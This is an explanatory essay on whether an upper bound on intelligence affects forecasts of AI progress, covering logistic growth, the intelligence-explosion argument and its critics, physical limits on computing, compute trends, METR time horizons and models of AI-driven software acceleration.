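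His argument does answer part of Steven Pinker's objection that a faster thinker still has to wait for experiments. A more intelligent scientist might choose her experiments well enough to need only a third as many, which would cut nine years of experiments to three.

Intelligence can help researchers invent a better drug, which they can test on far fewer patients, but it may not shorten the wait for results. Suppose a disease kills half of its patients. To show reliably that a drug reduces this to 48%, researchers need about 10,000 patients in each of two groups. For a drug that reduces it to 5%, they need only about a dozen in each. But if patients usually die about five years after diagnosis, the researchers still have to wait years to see who survives, unless they find an earlier sign of recovery that they can trust.

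## Upper bounds in forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters usually predict AI progress by extending a trend, such as the rise in test scores or in the computing power developers use. An upper bound on intelligence changes such a forecast only if it alters the trend during the forecast period.

### Why early data barely reveal a ceiling

The logistic curve is the simplest growth curve with a ceiling. It rises almost exponentially at first and then flattens, like the number of bacteria in a dish as their food runs out. If a quantity starts at 1 and has a growth rate *r* and a ceiling *K*, its value at time *t* is

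*K* / (1 + (*K* − 1) × e^(−*rt*))

Suppose two quantities both have a growth rate of 0.5, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 10,000. The last column shows exponential growth at the same rate.

| Time | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 10,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 8 | 36 | 54 | 55 |
| 12 | 80 | 388 | 403 |
| 20 | 100 | 6,900 | 22,000 |

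At time 4, the two quantities differ by only 6%, although one ceiling is a hundred times as high as the other. A forecaster whose measurements are off by 10% could not tell which curve she was looking at. Even with better measurements, she might attribute the gap to a slightly lower growth rate. By time 20, the quantity with the higher ceiling is 69 times as large as the other.

Suppose that a value of 5 corresponds to human-level AI. The quantity with the lower ceiling reaches 5 at time 3.30, and the other reaches it at time 3.22. With a ceiling of 6, human-level AI would not arrive until time 6.4, and with a ceiling of 4 it would never arrive. The date therefore depends much on the ceiling only if the ceiling is below the human level or just above it. How far AI eventually goes beyond that level depends almost entirely on the ceiling.

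### The argument for an intelligence explosion

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of these activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

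The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument in steps in 2010. In his version, people will build an AI as intelligent as themselves, this will lead to an AI more intelligent than any person, and repeated improvements will lead to one that exceeds people in intelligence by as much as people exceed mice. The last step works if a gain in intelligence always brings a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

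Chalmers considered several ways that step could fail. There may be "limits in intelligence space", so that no possible system is much more intelligent than people. Returns may also diminish. If every generation of AI were 10% more intelligent than the one before, a hundred generations would multiply intelligence by almost 14,000. But if the gains halved each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, even infinitely many generations would raise it by only 21%. Diminishing returns can therefore limit intelligence even if neither physics nor the definition of intelligence does.

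Chalmers saw little reason to think that human intelligence is close to the limit of what is possible. He argued against diminishing returns on the grounds that small differences in ability between people lead to large differences in what they can design, and he compared Alan Turing with an average person as an example. This is fair evidence of high returns around the human level, but weaker evidence about a system whose predecessors have already found the easier improvements.

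In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that such growth is unlikely to last long enough to produce the machines that Good imagined, because ideas get harder to find and a single slow step can hold up a whole process. He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance, as in chess. Computer chips are a well-known example of ideas getting harder to find. Economists estimate that maintaining the regular doubling of transistors on a chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

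Genewein and colleagues reply that AI could supply those researchers quickly. A company with an AI as capable as a human researcher might run 18 times as many copies within hours by reassigning computers from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. They limit this argument to the thinking that research requires, since the copies would still have to wait for experiments.

The reply is strong if research gets harder with time, but weaker if research gets harder with each discovery. In that case, researchers who work 18 times as fast also reach the hard problems in an eighteenth of the time. The outcome then depends on whether each discovery adds more to the AI's research ability than to the difficulty of the next discovery. Thorstad's point about steady gains also depends on the scale, since steady progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can correspond to exponential growth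 in time horizons.

A true explosion would be hyperbolic, meaning the growth rate rises with the quantity until the quantity becomes infinite at a definite date. Genewein and colleagues agree with Thorstad that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. They expect growth in any finite system to slow long before that date and follow an S-shaped curve, but they do not know when the slowdown would begin.

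### Physical limits on computing

Physics does set resource limits on any computer, and physicists have calculated several of them.

| Limit | What it restricts | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer | Energy needed to erase one bit | At least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature |
| Bremermann | Speed at which matter can process information | 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram |
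| Bekenstein | Information that fits in a given space with a given energy | 2.6 × 10⁴² bits for one kilogram within a radius of 10 centimetres |
| Lloyd | Operations by a one-kilogram computer that uses all its mass as energy | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ per second |

Landauer's limit is the most useful for comparison with present machines. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and uses 700 watts, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and the chip uses about 240,000 times that minimum. If engineers doubled energy efficiency every two years, they would reach the limit in about 36 years.

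The figure of 1,000 bits is a rough assumption, and newer chips are more efficient. Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. A computer that could run all its steps in reverse would avoid most erasure and could in principle use even less energy, though nobody has built a practical one.

The other limits are much further away. The computer that the physicist Seth Lloyd described in 2000 would perform about 10³⁵ times as many operations per second as the H100. But it would reach about a billion degrees and behave much like an explosion, so its speed doesn't indicate what engineers could build.

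Faster computers would not remove the limits of logic either. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that every intelligent machine is a physical object and that, as far as physicists know, an ordinary computer with enough time and memory could compute anything that any physical process can. A quantum computer, for example, can factor large numbers much faster, but it cannot work out whether every given program will ever stop.

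None of these figures directly bounds intelligence, because the same amount of computation can produce very different decisions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms reduced the computing power needed to match the basic text prediction of GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700. A physical limit may also make perfection impossible but have little effect in practice. For example, chess programs play extremely well without searching the whole game.

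Someone who thinks that intelligence levels off, as Chollet does for learning efficiency, can accept every number in the table. Computing power could grow a hundred-thousandfold while decisions hardly improved, either because the programs were poor or because the task left little room to do better. The claim that intelligence levels off near the human level requires evidence about tasks, and the evidence from games, forecasting and persuasion varies too much to support it in general.

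### Projections of computing power

Genewein and colleagues combine three trends from the past decade or longer to project effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency.

| Trend | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5 times | 58 times |
| Spending on hardware | 2.5 times | 9,500 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3 times | 59,000 times |
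| All three | 11.25 times | 32 billion times |

The forecast rounds the total down to tenfold growth per year, which compounds to ten-billionfold growth in ten years. By then, each copy of an AI system running today could have multiplied into more copies than there are people.

Spending is the trend least likely to last. If the world started at $100 billion a year and multiplied its spending by 2.5 every year, ten years later it would be spending about $950 trillion a year, roughly eight times what the world economy now produces annually. A forecaster can predict this resource limit, unlike a distant upper bound on intelligence.

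Genewein and colleagues also estimate that if spending stopped growing, the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work would still fall at least fourfold each year. At a fourfold rate, work that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Cheap access to today's abilities could therefore change a great deal even if no AI ever became more capable, though more advanced systems might use up much of the extra computing power.

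A ten-billionfold increase in effective compute does not mean a ten-billionfold increase in intelligence. If each tenfold increase adds the same amount of ability, exponential growth in effective compute brings only steady progress. Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch AI data in which each tenfold increase adds about 15 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Genewein and colleagues leave open whether abilities will grow steadily, exponentially or at some rate in between.

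They also list seven frictions that might slow or stop progress from AGI to ASI, each with something that might counteract it.

| Possible friction | What might counteract it |
|---|---|
| Developers run out of good training data | Simulations and data generated by AI |
| Money, energy or materials run short | Income from AI and greater efficiency |
| Present neural networks are not enough | New methods |
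| Research gets harder | AI that chooses better experiments |
| AI cannot form concepts that people lack | Learning directly from the world, or large groups of AI systems |
| Nobody can test superhuman ability properly | Tests that AI helps to create |
| Governments or the public slow development | Economic and military competition |

The fifth friction, which they call the abstraction barrier, comes closest to a ceiling near the human level. They imagine training a modern model on as much text as today, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Isaac Newton. They doubt it would arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. If AI systems mostly recombine human concepts, a single system might stay close to the human level, although millions of fast copies working together could still go well beyond it.

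The example is less decisive than it looks, because people also needed instruments, experiments and more than two centuries to get from pre-Newtonian physics to relativity. A fair test would let the AI make its own observations instead of only thinking about old books, which is also the remedy Genewein and colleagues propose.

Progress could also stop because AI systems become too difficult to test. Developers improve these systems by measuring which changes help, and they often rely on answers that people can check. If nobody can tell a slightly superhuman answer from a greatly superhuman one, developers may not know which system to keep. AI progress would then level off even though much greater intelligence was possible, so a plateau alone would not show that intelligence has an upper bound. Genewein and colleagues treat each of the seven frictions as an open research question and do not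 estimate how likely any of them is to matter.

### Time horizons and the date of human-level AI

A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR estimates it by giving the model tasks, mostly in software, and fitting a curve to the results. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-5 at 214 minutes and GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes, though a correction in March reduced the values of recent models by up to 20%.

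The time horizon has no maximum, but the available tasks limit how high a horizon can be measured. In May 2026, METR listed the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as at least 16 hours and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A model with a 20-hour horizon and one with a 200-hour horizon might therefore get almost the same results.

METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but every 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months. To estimate when a model with a 16-hour horizon will have a successor with a horizon of one working month (about 167 hours), a forecaster can try different growth rates and ceilings in the logistic formula.

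| Doubling time at first | Ceiling | Time to reach 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | None | 13.5 months |
| 4 months | 10,000 hours | 13.6 months |
| 4 months | 334 hours | 17.3 months |
| 7 months | None | 23.7 months |

A ceiling of 10,000 hours delays the result by less than three days. Even a ceiling only twice as high as the target makes less difference than lengthening the doubling time from four months to seven.

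The assumption that the doubling time stays the same matters even more. Suppose full automation of coding requires 12 more doublings, and the next one takes four months. Full automation would take four years if the doubling time stayed constant, about two and a half years if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, and about seven years if each took 10% more. In the faster case, the formula gives an infinite time horizon after 40 months, so it should not be extrapolated that far.

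This choice has a large effect in the *AI Futures Model*, a prominent forecast by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*. The model predicts when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding and ASI. When it was introduced in December 2025, it put full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group expected AI to speed up research less before then.

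One parameter of the model determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing that parameter could move the forecast date for the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. The note argues that the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the parameter's value, and that measuring how much AI speeds up actual work would give much narrower estimates. Uncertainty about when AI will reach human level thus comes mainly from the rate of progress and what researchers measure, and hardly at all from a distant upper bound on intelligence.

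### Whether AI progress can sustain itself

How fast AI improves beyond the human level depends on a feedback loop. More capable AI does more research, which makes algorithms more efficient, which in turn makes AI more capable. If progress keeps speeding up without more people or computers, Cunningham and colleagues call it a "self-sustaining acceleration".

They calculate the strength of the loop in three steps. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient. From Epoch AI's data, they estimate that each 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's ECI score. The third step, how much one ECI point increases research effort, is the least certain, so they ask how large that increase would have to be.

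If each ECI point raises research effort by about 15%, each point leads to another. This is because 15% more effort makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, which adds about one ECI point (15 × 0.065). If a point raises effort by less than 15%, each round of improvement is smaller than the one before.

To estimate the real value, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When the older model came out, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, engineers at Anthropic reported that using Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, AI speeds up its own development considerably, but the effect is limited, because one extra point leads to about 0.6 of a point, then 0.35 and so on, for a total of about 2.4 points.

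Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would make the loop weaker. They also think each ECI point now adds more to research than it used to, so an average over 16 points may understate what a point adds today. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The conclusion is also sensitive to the first step. One listed estimate has the efficiency of algorithms growing tenfold each year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. But research effort may have grown faster too, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months. The calculation is therefore more useful for identifying what to measure than for determining which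 side of the threshold AI is on.

Even if the loop passed the threshold, tight limits on how much AI can improve particular parts of the work could soon weaken it. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that each use half the computing power. If AI makes one process 100 times as efficient but cannot improve the other, training still needs 50.5% of the original computing power. Similarly, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", periods of rapid progress that end when the parts AI can improve no longer matter much.

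They also distinguish narrow abilities from broad ones. AI might become very good at making algorithms more efficient, where a computer can quickly check the result, while improving more slowly at medicine or management. The loop would keep running because it needs only the narrow abilities, but its effects in other fields would depend on how much of the progress carried over.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also considers the delay before an improvement speeds up research. Suppose each generation of AI is 50% better than the last. If developers need a year to train, test and start using each generation, AI becomes 50% better in a year. If they need only a month, it becomes about 130 times as good in a year. A longer delay gives people more time to notice what is happening and respond, but it does not lower the upper bound.

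### How far better software could go

Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* considers an intelligence explosion in which AI improves only the software and runs it on existing chips. This would avoid the years it takes to build chip factories, a delay that critics of an intelligence explosion often point out. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, calls a system that can fully automate AI research an ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation".

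Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model software progress after an ASARA is deployed. Their result depends on how much the ASARA speeds up progress at first, whether progress then accelerates, and how far software is from its "effective limits". Whether progress accelerates depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. They put *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

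They estimate that software could become between a million and 10¹⁶ times as efficient before it reached its limits, which is about 20 to 53 doublings. For a simplified calculation of how this limit interacts with *r*, suppose the first doubling takes one month and *r* stays the same until software reaches the limit.

| *r* | Time to become a million times as efficient | Time to become 10¹⁶ times as efficient |
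|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14 years | 4,300 years |
| 1.0 | 20 months | 53 months |
| 1.2 | 8.3 months | 9.1 months |

If *r* is 1.2, raising the ceiling ten-billionfold lets software get much further but lengthens the explosion by less than a month, because the last doublings take only a few hours each. If *r* is 0.8, the higher ceiling makes no practical difference, because progress slows long before software reaches it. Whether the ceiling matters therefore depends on a fairly small change in *r*, well within the range that Davidson and Houlden consider plausible. In reality, nobody could train and test a new system in a few hours, so delays would make the explosion last longer when *r* is 1.2.

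Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations with values drawn from their ranges. They measured progress in years at the recent pace, counting each tenfold increase in effective compute as one year.

| Progress at the recent pace | Chance that it happens within one year | Chance that it happens within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

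Their ceiling allows 6 to 16 years of progress, so it never rules out three years' worth, but it rules out ten years' worth in roughly 40 to 50% of cases, depending on how one spreads the probability over the range. A ceiling of two years' worth would reduce all four chances to zero, even if nothing else changed.

The evidence for the position of the ceiling is weak. Davidson and Houlden first estimate that, if training the first ASARA takes 10²⁸ operations, software could improve about ten-thousandfold before it learned as efficiently as a human brain. Improvements beyond that point, such as better data and learning methods, would bring a further gain of a hundredfold to a trillionfold. One of them explained in a comment on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* that these figures came from asking various people how large such gains might be and having others review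 the answers, and acknowledged that the true uncertainty is much larger than the simulations assume.

Gains in software efficiency can also go to running more copies of an AI, or running them faster, rather than making each one more intelligent. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a million times as much effective compute could turn 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top human experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, into 30 million that think 120 times as fast. Each would also be more capable than the best human expert, by about three times the gap between the best expert and a typical one. Most of the increase would therefore go to more copies and speed. If the compute needed rises in proportion to both, they account for a factor of 4,000 and leave a factor of 250 for making each copy more capable.

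The AI Futures Model also separates the amount of research from its quality, treating "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, as a different ability from writing code. In the model, once AI surpasses the best human researchers, its better taste drives the further acceleration towards ASI. METR's simpler model does not separate the two abilities, so it predicts when AI will automate research but leaves out this later acceleration.

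A limit on research taste would hardly change when AI catches up with human researchers, but it could greatly change how fast research moves after that. If the best possible choice of experiments is five times as productive as a top human researcher's choice, better taste can make research at most five times as fast with the same computers. If it is a thousand times as productive, the same computers could support much faster progress. Nobody can measure this limit yet, because the best researchers observed so far are human.

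The model also requires an assumption about how fast research would go if coding were instant and only experiments took time. Its 90% range for that speed runs from 2 to 201, a factor of about 100. Better measurements could narrow this range before AI surpasses human researchers. A company could give some teams much more AI coding help than others, keep their computing power the same, and compare how much they achieve.
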